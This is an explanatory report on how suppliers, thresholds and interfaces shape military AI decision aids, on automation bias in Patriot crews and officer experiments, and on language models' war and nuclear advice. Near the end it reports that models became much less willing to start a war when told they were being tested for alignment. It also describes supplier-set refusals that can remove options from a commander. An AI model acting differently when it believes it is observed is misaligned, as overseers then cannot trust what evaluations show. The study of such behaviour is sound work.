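# Outside Influence on Military AI Decision Aids and the Commander's Independent Judgement

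## How an outside designer's choices reach a military decision

A military decision aid, also called a decision support system, is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends actions, for the person who makes the decision. Armed forces use it to follow friendly and enemy units on a map, choose targets, plan supplies and assess crises. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand, largely as intricate decision trees. Developers now increasingly train the software on large amounts of data, so its rules come from the training rather than from a programmer.

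Militaries have adopted AI decision aids quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) names Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System as working examples, and reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) held licences for Maven. Private companies design, train, host and update much of the American software. These companies are outside the chain of command, as are the foreign governments, allies and attackers who may also find ways to alter the software. Any of them can be an outside party to a decision, meaning someone who has no authority over the commander but whose choices change what the commander's software shows or recommends.

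A human still signs the order, but how far the decision is their own depends on what was done to the information before they saw it.

### From sensor data to a signature

American doctrine allows 72 hours for planning a day of air strikes. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's account, the staff turn guidance from higher headquarters into a directive, spend about a day developing and nominating targets, and produce one prioritised target list. Planners then match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, tankers and escorts, and write the result into an air tasking order, which directs every sortie over 24 hours. Staffs have done most of the target-list work in Excel and PowerPoint, and the copies at different commands have stopped matching. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no tool that manages the whole air cycle. For Army artillery, Maven already handles much of the same process.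 Once a person approves a target, the software sends the target data and the fire orders to the guns.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a more advanced aid would be used. Analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts in which civilians mention troop movements. It then produces a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for an option that uses only forces already in position. The revised option has a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate. The officer,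 the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

That last step is a real and hard decision, but somebody else had already settled most of its terms. A designer decided to count a civilian's post as evidence and how much weight to give it. Candidates that scored too low never reached the analyst. The memo describes the options as optimised to minimise risk to civilians and to friendly forces, but no program can minimise both without some rate of exchange between them. Whoever wrote that rate into the software made a moral choice that the lawyer in the room may never see.

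### Who supplies which part

An outsider can supply at least six parts of a decision aid: the data, the labels, the model, the interface, the hosting and the updates. Maven is the best-documented case. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and has drawn on more since. The choice of sources limits what the aid can show, so a road that no feed covers appears empty on the map even if there are vehicles on it.

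A vision model learns to find tanks from pictures in which people have already marked the tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven's vision models learned from millions of labelled images. Each label follows a rule that somebody wrote. Such a rule can determine whether a pickup truck with a gun on the back belongs in the same class as one carrying pipes, years before an officer faces that question in the field.

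The models have had several makers. According to CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a government body, handled production of the vision models, while the company Anthropic supplied the language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A model's training also limits where it works. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to identify flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston and might not do well over Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators can sometimes, but not always, notice such a failure themselves.

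Palantir, a data company, integrates the parts and provides the interface. On screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. In public demonstrations, a user compares possible strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. The designer chooses these columns, and the officer has to remember or think to ask about anything they leave out. Wood and colleagues list these framing effects among the ways a decision aid can undermine careful judgement, even when every figure on the screen is correct.

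Hosting further limits which models a command can use. Maven runs on classified networks, and CSIS notes that this severely restricts the available language models. A command may be free in principle to pick any model but find that only one company's product works on its network.

Updates keep changing the designer's choices after a system is in use. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in 90-day cycles with at least 21 companies, while the contractor ECS Federal added and dropped suppliers. It also provides the best evidence that users can influence developers. When soldiers noticed that shifting weather had degraded an algorithm, they got the developers to improve it. A unit that works closely with engineers has a say in the product that a unit receiving only finished updates lacks.

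### What a signature proves

A signature establishes who is responsible for an order, but it is weak evidence of how the signer reached the decision, since a person can sign after an hour's scrutiny or after a glance. Independent judgement is the commander's ability to see what the aid left out, check the basis for its advice and decide differently in the time available.

To see what the aid left out, the commander or the staff need access to the candidates it discarded, the options it never offered and the requests it refused. To check the grounds for a recommendation, they must be able to open the image or intercept behind it and know which version of the model produced it. To decide otherwise, the commander needs a workable alternative, such as a second plan or the freedom to wait. The definition concerns an ability, so the rate of disagreement does not measure it. A commander may judge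 independently and still accept all forty recommendations after checking them, or may strike out every fifth name only to look careful.

Adequate time is the condition least likely to be met. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped to use Maven to make a thousand high-quality decisions in an hour to select or dismiss targets, and that the targeting cell that had demonstrated the system's capabilities had about 20 people. If they split the work evenly, each decision would get about 72 seconds of one person's attention. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public, cites reports that in the war against Iran the system brought matters to senior commanders for decision in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take.

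The effect of speed on judgement depends on how the time saved is used. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Maven project, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If the hours saved went into analysis, commanders would judge better than before, but those hours can also be used to strike more targets. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible earlier, so at least some of the time saved seems to have been used that way.

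Automation can also leave people with very little of the work. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with company representatives that users can automate Palantir's platform to the point where a person only approves the target and the system makes every other connection between sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier gave this approval over a phone or tablet link. A screen that size can fit a picture and a button but has much less room to explain the reasons for choosing the target.

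There is still a reasonable case for delegating some decisions. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats a commander's judgement as a resource that runs down with use and recovers at a limited rate. In its example, enemy aircraft and ground units, manned and unmanned, mobilise at scale before any shot is fired or war is declared. A commander who insists on making every choice herself may make the important ones badly. She could let an automatic system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and drones, and keep her attention for the other decisions. The argument is strong for narrow tasks with clear triggers, but weaker where the software determines which questions count as important, because the commander then no longer chooses what to delegate.

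American policy has mostly overlooked AI decision aids. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision aids. They attribute this to what they call a flawed presumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. Researchers can test part of that presumption by studying automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject it. But even an officer without this bias would still be choosing from a list that someone else drew up.

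### The value inside a threshold

An outside designer can shape the list of candidates partly through the decision threshold. The software scores each object or person and flags those above the threshold for action. This engineering setting also determines how bad it is to flag something wrongly compared with missing something that should be flagged.

Let p be the probability that a candidate is a valid target, W the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a valid target. A strike is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Striking is therefore preferable when

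(1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to p > W/(W + M).

Anyone who sets the threshold at t also sets the ratio W/M at t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.9, a wrongful strike counts as nine times as bad as a miss (0.9/0.1). At 0.6, it counts as one and a half times as bad (0.6/0.4).

Medical statisticians have used the same rule for years. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* starts from the harm ratio of four and calculates the threshold as 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. The patient's threshold is low because he fears a missed cancer more than an unnecessary biopsy, whereas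 a high threshold for air strikes reflects a greater fear of striking wrongly than of missing a target.

An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. A system holds 200 candidate targets with scores between 0.6 and 0.9, averaging 0.75. At a threshold of 0.9, the commander sees none of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds all 200 to the commander's list. If the scores are accurate, about 150 of these are valid targets and about 50 are wrong. Vickers and colleagues calculate a "net benefit" by subtracting false positives from true positives, with each false positive weighted by the odds at the threshold. (They also divide by the number of cases, which does not affect the comparison here.) With the same model and candidates, the change is worth 150 − 9 × 50 = −300 to a person who thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a miss, and 150 − 1.5 × 50 = +75 to a person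 who thinks it is one and a half times as bad.

The commander sees only the names that score above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the screen doesn't show that about 150 valid targets fall below it. With a threshold of 0.6, the 50 mistaken entries look like all the others unless the interface displays the scores, and even then the commander has to know what a score of 0.65 means.

A score of 0.65 may not mean a 65 percent chance that a candidate is valid. Deriving the threshold from the costs requires a calibrated model, one for which three-quarters of the candidates scored at 0.75 are valid. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used programming library scikit-learn, also says that a developer can take the threshold straight from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Such data are seldom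 available in war. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, but only 70 percent of the candidates with that score are valid. The real ratio of valid to invalid candidates at the threshold is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, instead of nine, although nobody changed the setting. A move to new terrain or an update could cause this.

A developer can also build the value judgement into the training data instead of the threshold. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which the scikit-learn guide cites for its rule, proves that a developer can in principle account for unequal costs by changing the proportion of negative examples in the training set. An officer who asked to see the threshold would then see no sign of those unequal costs. The paper also argues, however, that such rebalancing has little effect with some standard methods.

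The law of armed conflict gives a good reason not to let a fixed threshold decide which trucks to attack. It forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that comparison needs a judgement in each case. A fixed threshold gives the same W to a truck in open desert and a truck outside a clinic. Even when people make the judgement themselves, the threshold still affects which trucks they consider.

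Designers can defend a low setting as cautious if human review works, because the line only selects candidates for people to check, and showing them a doubtful name is better than hiding a real threat. If reviewers catch four in five of the 50 wrong names, ten get through, but if they are hurried and catch only one in five, 40 do. A designer who picks 0.6 is relying on thorough review, while the reviewers may be relying on the designer's judgement. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. They can do so only if the supplier lets them change the settings.

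### Five routes for a supplier, six controls for a state

Thresholds are one of several channels. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five routes by which a commercial supplier can shape military decisions without formal authority over them. The paper is a conceptual preprint with no experiments. Wei's listed affiliation is a college of plant protection at a Chinese university and Shu's is an "Institute of Energetic Paradigm", so neither writes from a defence institution. The design they recommend is a public version of that same paradigm, whose inner methods they do not disclose. Their lists provide a useful vocabulary, but evidence that the routes matter in practice has to come from actual cases.

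One way a supplier can influence a military decision is by restricting what its model can be used for, which Wei and Shu call policy injection. The supplier can train or configure the model to decline certain requests (a refusal), or it can set a usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not use the model for. Such restrictions are routine in an office, but in a targeting cell a refusal can leave an option off the commander's list.

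Version drift occurs when a supplier changes the model, its safety filters or the conditions of access, and the system's recommendations change as a result. Even an improvement can alter the pattern of errors that a staff has learned to expect. Unless the military has the right to freeze a version or return to an earlier one, it depends on the supplier's timetable.

A supplier can have withdrawal leverage without taking any action. Once a headquarters has built its routines around one product, the supplier's ability to suspend, narrow, delay or reprice the service strengthens its position in any negotiation.

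Audit asymmetry arises when the supplier holds records that the military cannot see. If the military has only the supplier's documentation and the model's outputs, it may be unable to reconstruct why the system suppressed, altered or refused something at a critical moment. This limits a commander's independent judgement, because the commander cannot check reasons recorded only on the company's servers.

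The last route, which Wei and Shu call normative drift through convenience, is the slowest. Operators and procurement officers gradually adjust their expectations to what the product does easily, until the institution's habits resemble the vendor's rules. This route is also the hardest to prove, since it leaves no refused request or cancelled contract. None of the five routes requires bad intent. Wei and Shu see them as the result of normal commercial management applied to an unusual kind of customer.

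Against these routes they set decision sovereignty, a state's retained control over an AI-supported decision, which they divide into six elements:

- policy: which kinds of output may inform which kinds of action
- routing: which model, fallback or reviewer handles a task
- version: when to replace, freeze, upgrade or roll back a model
- constraints: what the system refuses, when it passes a case upwards and which uses are off limits
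- audit: the logs, the origin of the data and the means of reviewing both
- action: final approval of a recommendation, above all where force is involved

The person who signs the order supplies the last element and may supply none of the others. Wei and Shu therefore conclude that a system can keep a human in the loop and still lack decision sovereignty if a supplier determines the options and the limits. In their view, a state can also rely heavily on commercial models and stay in control, provided that it owns the software layer that governs their use.

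The list of routes fits a supplier who acts after delivery, for example by refusing, updating or withdrawing. It fits less well with a default that shipped with the product and nobody has questioned since, such as the line at 0.6. Wei and Shu come closest to that case when they warn that human oversight becomes fragile if outsiders control the menu of options, refusals and defaults.

Their six elements also describe a state's position, which may differ from that of its officers. A defence ministry could write its own software, freeze the version, keep every log and set the threshold at 0.6 without telling anyone in the field. The ministry would then hold all six elements, but a brigade commander reading the resulting list would know no more about the 50 wrong names than if a company had chosen the threshold.

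## Do officers follow the machine? Patriot crews and later experiments

A low threshold puts wrong names on a commander's list, but those names do harm only if people act on them. A designer's choices therefore matter more when users readily accept what the software shows them. The best-documented failures come from air defence, where crews have used highly automated aids since the 1980s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing three airmen.

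### What the Patriot crews saw

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry into the incident. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at it. The crew queried the track through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, to which a friendly aircraft replies with a code, and got no answer. It had about a minute to decide, and it fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

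The Patriot computer classified a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a bomber descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. It did not say who chose them, so its findings do not establish how much of the fault lay with Raytheon, the manufacturer, or with the Army, its customer.

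Broad criteria have the same effect as a low decision threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that they flag every real anti-radiation missile and also one friendly flight in 2,000. Over 20,000 flights, they produce ten false alarms. If the enemy fires two real missiles in that time, ten of the twelve missile symbols that crews see are friendly aircraft. A crew that knew these odds would have reason to hesitate, but the screen did not show any odds. Patriot's computers present their conclusions to the crew as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains.

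The other safeguards failed too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. (The board calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the crew worked without its own link to headquarters, not that the missile launched itself.) Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

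Much less is public about the F/A-18, which Patriot missiles hit on 2 April. The findings took more than 20 months to come out, according to a Washington Post article reposted in the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. According to the same article, the military's summary gave no reason for the mistake. By the time the findings came out, the Army had introduced new safety measures intended to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense.

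On at least one occasion, an employee of the manufacturer stopped a crew from trusting the screen. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who remembered a Raytheon technical representative bursting in and telling the crew not to shoot. The crew was lucky he was there, but it depended on an outsider to doubt the system.

### Who was in control

Patriot can engage targets in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that meets set parameters unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default, and that the Army preferred it for its speed. But in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified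 track. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the decision to fire itself.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a paper published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The mode switch then makes little difference, because the person at the console approves whatever the software proposes.

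The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the panel found that the system had too much autonomy, that the troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, that the identification systems performed poorly, and that nobody could combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the panel, whose members were puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

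The crews had reason to trust the software. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reports that Patriot shot down all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. Counting the two friendly aircraft, that makes eleven engagements, which fits the 18 percent fratricide rate that prompted the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study the crews' performance. Nine successes out of nine are a good reason to believe a ballistic missile symbol, but not a symbol that classes a low-flying track as some other kind of missile. A crew that has learned to trust "the system" may not separate the two. Training probably made this worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened.

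### Similar automation under Navy rules

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, to separate the machine's design from the way a service uses it. The two systems have closely matching functions: both can identify tracks automatically, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire unaided while a person retains the power to stop them. The Army favoured the automatic setting in its doctrine and relied on rote drills in training. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they can do by hand even in an automatic mode. In its 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

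Under the same manual, sailors also had to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Even with a more sceptical doctrine, sailors still needed a default for the last minute, and the Navy's was the same as the one that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

The Navy's approach had its own disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the West Point study, describes the crew as rejecting Aegis's information and treats this as algorithm aversion, the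 tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues write instead that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If they are right, more trust in the machine would not have helped, because the crew had not taken in what it displayed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's brief, argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. The Aegis comparison counts against the second claim, since two services gave people quite different roles around similar automation. The Tornado inquiry supports a more mixed view. The broad criteria were in the software, and the Defense Science Board also criticised Patriot's displays, but the armed forces were responsible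 for the training, the missing codes and the rules of engagement. Still, the crew's trust would have done no harm that night if the system had displayed the right symbol.

A handful of accidents cannot show which doctrine is safer. A warship and an Army battery have different crews, missions and surroundings, and nobody can calculate comparable error rates from one airliner shot down in 1988 and two jets shot down in 2003. Experiments can hold more of these conditions constant.

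### Aircraft silhouettes at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, then received advice and could revise their answer. People with a little background in AI were the most likely to rely too heavily on the algorithm, while those with more background relied on it more appropriately. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

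In May 2025, the same two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, where 236 of the 529 cadets they invited took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds for each image and part of the aircraft was obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

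After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training, and they randomised whether the advice was right. These three variations gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the image.

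| Measure in the West Point study | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
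| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent are the most useful figures for automation bias, because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong. They also allow for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be led into an error by wrong AI advice, though they still were in about one case in twelve.

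Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The researchers regard this response as good calibration, and in ordinary life a well-tested system does deserve more trust. In practice, however, a supplier often writes the description or runs the tests behind it.

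The figures on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The study appears to count as averse every participant who did not switch after correct advice, including those who were already right. If half of the advice was correct, the 44 percent of all rounds counted as aversion is close to nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice images correctly, so many of them had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

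It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The public group answered only 52 percent of the practice images correctly, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five images give only a rough measure of skill. The public group also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. West Point also selects its students. The paper suggests that military education and training in AI may explain the result, but in the adjusted comparison neither participants' background in AI nor their attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice.

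### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment found even less deference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of a commercial vision system, and some of the labels were wrong.

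The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees chose correctly. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a fuller account of the same project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that the first 54 participants saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 people. They again found no significant effect.

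Although the trainees ignored the labels, they did not judge well on their own. In the clear footage, with a wrong label on the screen, the statistical model gives a 94 percent chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32 percent if the same person held an oddly shaped camera, which means most trainees would shoot the person with the camera. A correct label could have prevented that mistake, but correct labels made no significant difference either. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They base this on reading 68.9 percent as the rate of correct decisions when shooting was right, but their model implies a rate above 90 percent. The 68.9 percent figure fits the model much better as the share of shots that were justified, which would mean the trainees were too quick to fire.

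The finding of "no effect" is also imprecise, especially for the blurred footage. In blurred footage of a person with a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label, 90 percent with a correct one and 70 percent with none. A gap of 17 points or more would matter a great deal on a battlefield, but with only 27 participants the researchers could not distinguish it from chance. Yet 45.2 percent of the trainees said the labels had made their decision worse when the footage was blurred and the label wrong.

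The set-up encouraged distrust. The researchers told participants beforehand that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. Several also found the clips slow, so they had time to look for themselves.

Lushenko's research concerns officers' attitudes rather than their performance. His *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment, in which senior US officers judged descriptions of a system whose features the researcher varied. An earlier paper with Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* summarises the two studies as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about its proper use and oversight. Such answers are stronger evidence of what officers think they should do than of what they would do with a minute to decide about a symbol on the screen.

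### Why crews deferred and cadets did not

The most convincing explanation for the different results is what each person could check. The Australian trainees watched the stranger's hands, and in the easier rounds the West Point cadets could compare a wing with a guide. The Patriot crew could not see the Tornado. Its main evidence was a symbol that the computer had already interpreted. An IFF reply might have corrected the computer, but the lack of one was part of the reason for the classification. The crew is a doubtful case of automation bias because it had so little other evidence. Kahn and colleagues still use the term, with some justification, because the crew could have treated a crowded coalition airspace as a reason for doubt. But the crew also lacked a radio link, and better self-discipline alone would not have fixed that.

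Commanders who use a system such as Maven may be able to open the image behind a recommendation, but they cannot watch the street for themselves and seldom have time to open every image.

Time pressure alone does not explain the differences. The Patriot crew had about a minute and deferred to the machine, while the cadets had 10 seconds or less for each image and mostly kept to their own answers. How much a crew can do in a minute depends on whether it has anything to consult and how risky it is to wait. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was heading for its own position.

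Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rose, but this may not hold in combat. In a laboratory, caution usually means keeping one's own answer. A crew that thinks it is under attack knows that either firing or holding fire can get people killed, and may follow the machine's recommendation out of fear. None of the experiments reproduced that fear, and the cadets received only 0.1 percent of their course marks for taking part.

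An aid's track record probably matters as much. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War, although a government audit had traced a missed interception at Dhahran in that war to a software problem. The Australian trainees, by contrast, saw their aid fail within minutes, and the advice at West Point was wrong about half the time. No armed force would buy an aid that unreliable, so both experiments may underestimate deference to a reliable one. A supplier that makes its aid more accurate may prevent many errors but also make users less likely to catch those that remain.

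Experience could make an officer better at spotting false alarms or simply more used to approving what the system recommends, depending on what the service rewards. The Tornado inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but the crew's training had taught them to trust the system. West Point's courses stress the limits of AI as well as its uses.

None of these experiments followed officers through months of real operations, when they are tired, the aid has usually been right and colleagues are waiting for an answer. Press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza describe conditions closer to these, but the reports are disputed and are not controlled tests. The experiments also did not involve a headquarters staff, where an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each assume that someone else has checked the target. The West Point researchers propose team experiments and studies of mid-career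 officers. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend longer sessions with an aid that is right 80 percent of the time and displays its confidence.

The West Point design also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the aid did not alert them. Participants always gave their own answer before receiving advice. An officer working from a ranked list often sees the machine's answer first, and may never form a view about a vehicle that the list leaves out.

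## Do models from different makers give different military advice?

An officer who sees the machine's answer before forming a view depends a good deal on that answer. When the aid is a language model, the answer can be a whole course of action, such as a blockade or a nuclear threat. If two suppliers' models recommend different courses in the same crisis, a defence ministry that chooses a supplier also chooses between those recommendations, whether or not it knows this. Research on the question largely began with Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models act as national decision-makers in simulated crises and found that all five tended to escalate. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

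### Twenty models and one decision to go to war

The newest test covers 20 models from 13 developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, told each model that it led a country and was deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt forecast the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as either low or high, which makes 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times for every combination.

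The average rating was 20.7. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models, and the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on the ratings of the other three.

Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start the war. Civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 of them, mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. The relative weight on civilian victims hardly changed on average. Military victims and economic cost also lost weight, so the added sentence did not increase the weight on harm in general. The experiment shows only that the models' answers changed when the prompt said they were being tested, not that any model was deceiving anyone.

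Google made both the model with the smallest fall and the one with the largest, so a buyer could not have predicted either model's reaction from its maker. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped by 5.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

### Nuclear threats, model by model

Models differ more when they can choose how far to escalate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, the model recommended one of five responses to a crisis: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other scenarios concerned arms control, other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

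In the crises, the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent and 23 percent of their answers, respectively. Nearly all of these were threats. For every model, recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of answers.

To check whether chance could explain such gaps, the researchers took two models at a time, shuffled their answers within each scenario 10,000 times and compared the results with the real difference. Of the 28 pairs, 27 differed significantly on escalation. Ten pairs differed on arms control and five on other states' programmes, but none on whether to build nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no.

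A model that is cautious in one domain may not be cautious in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58 percent), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 percent).

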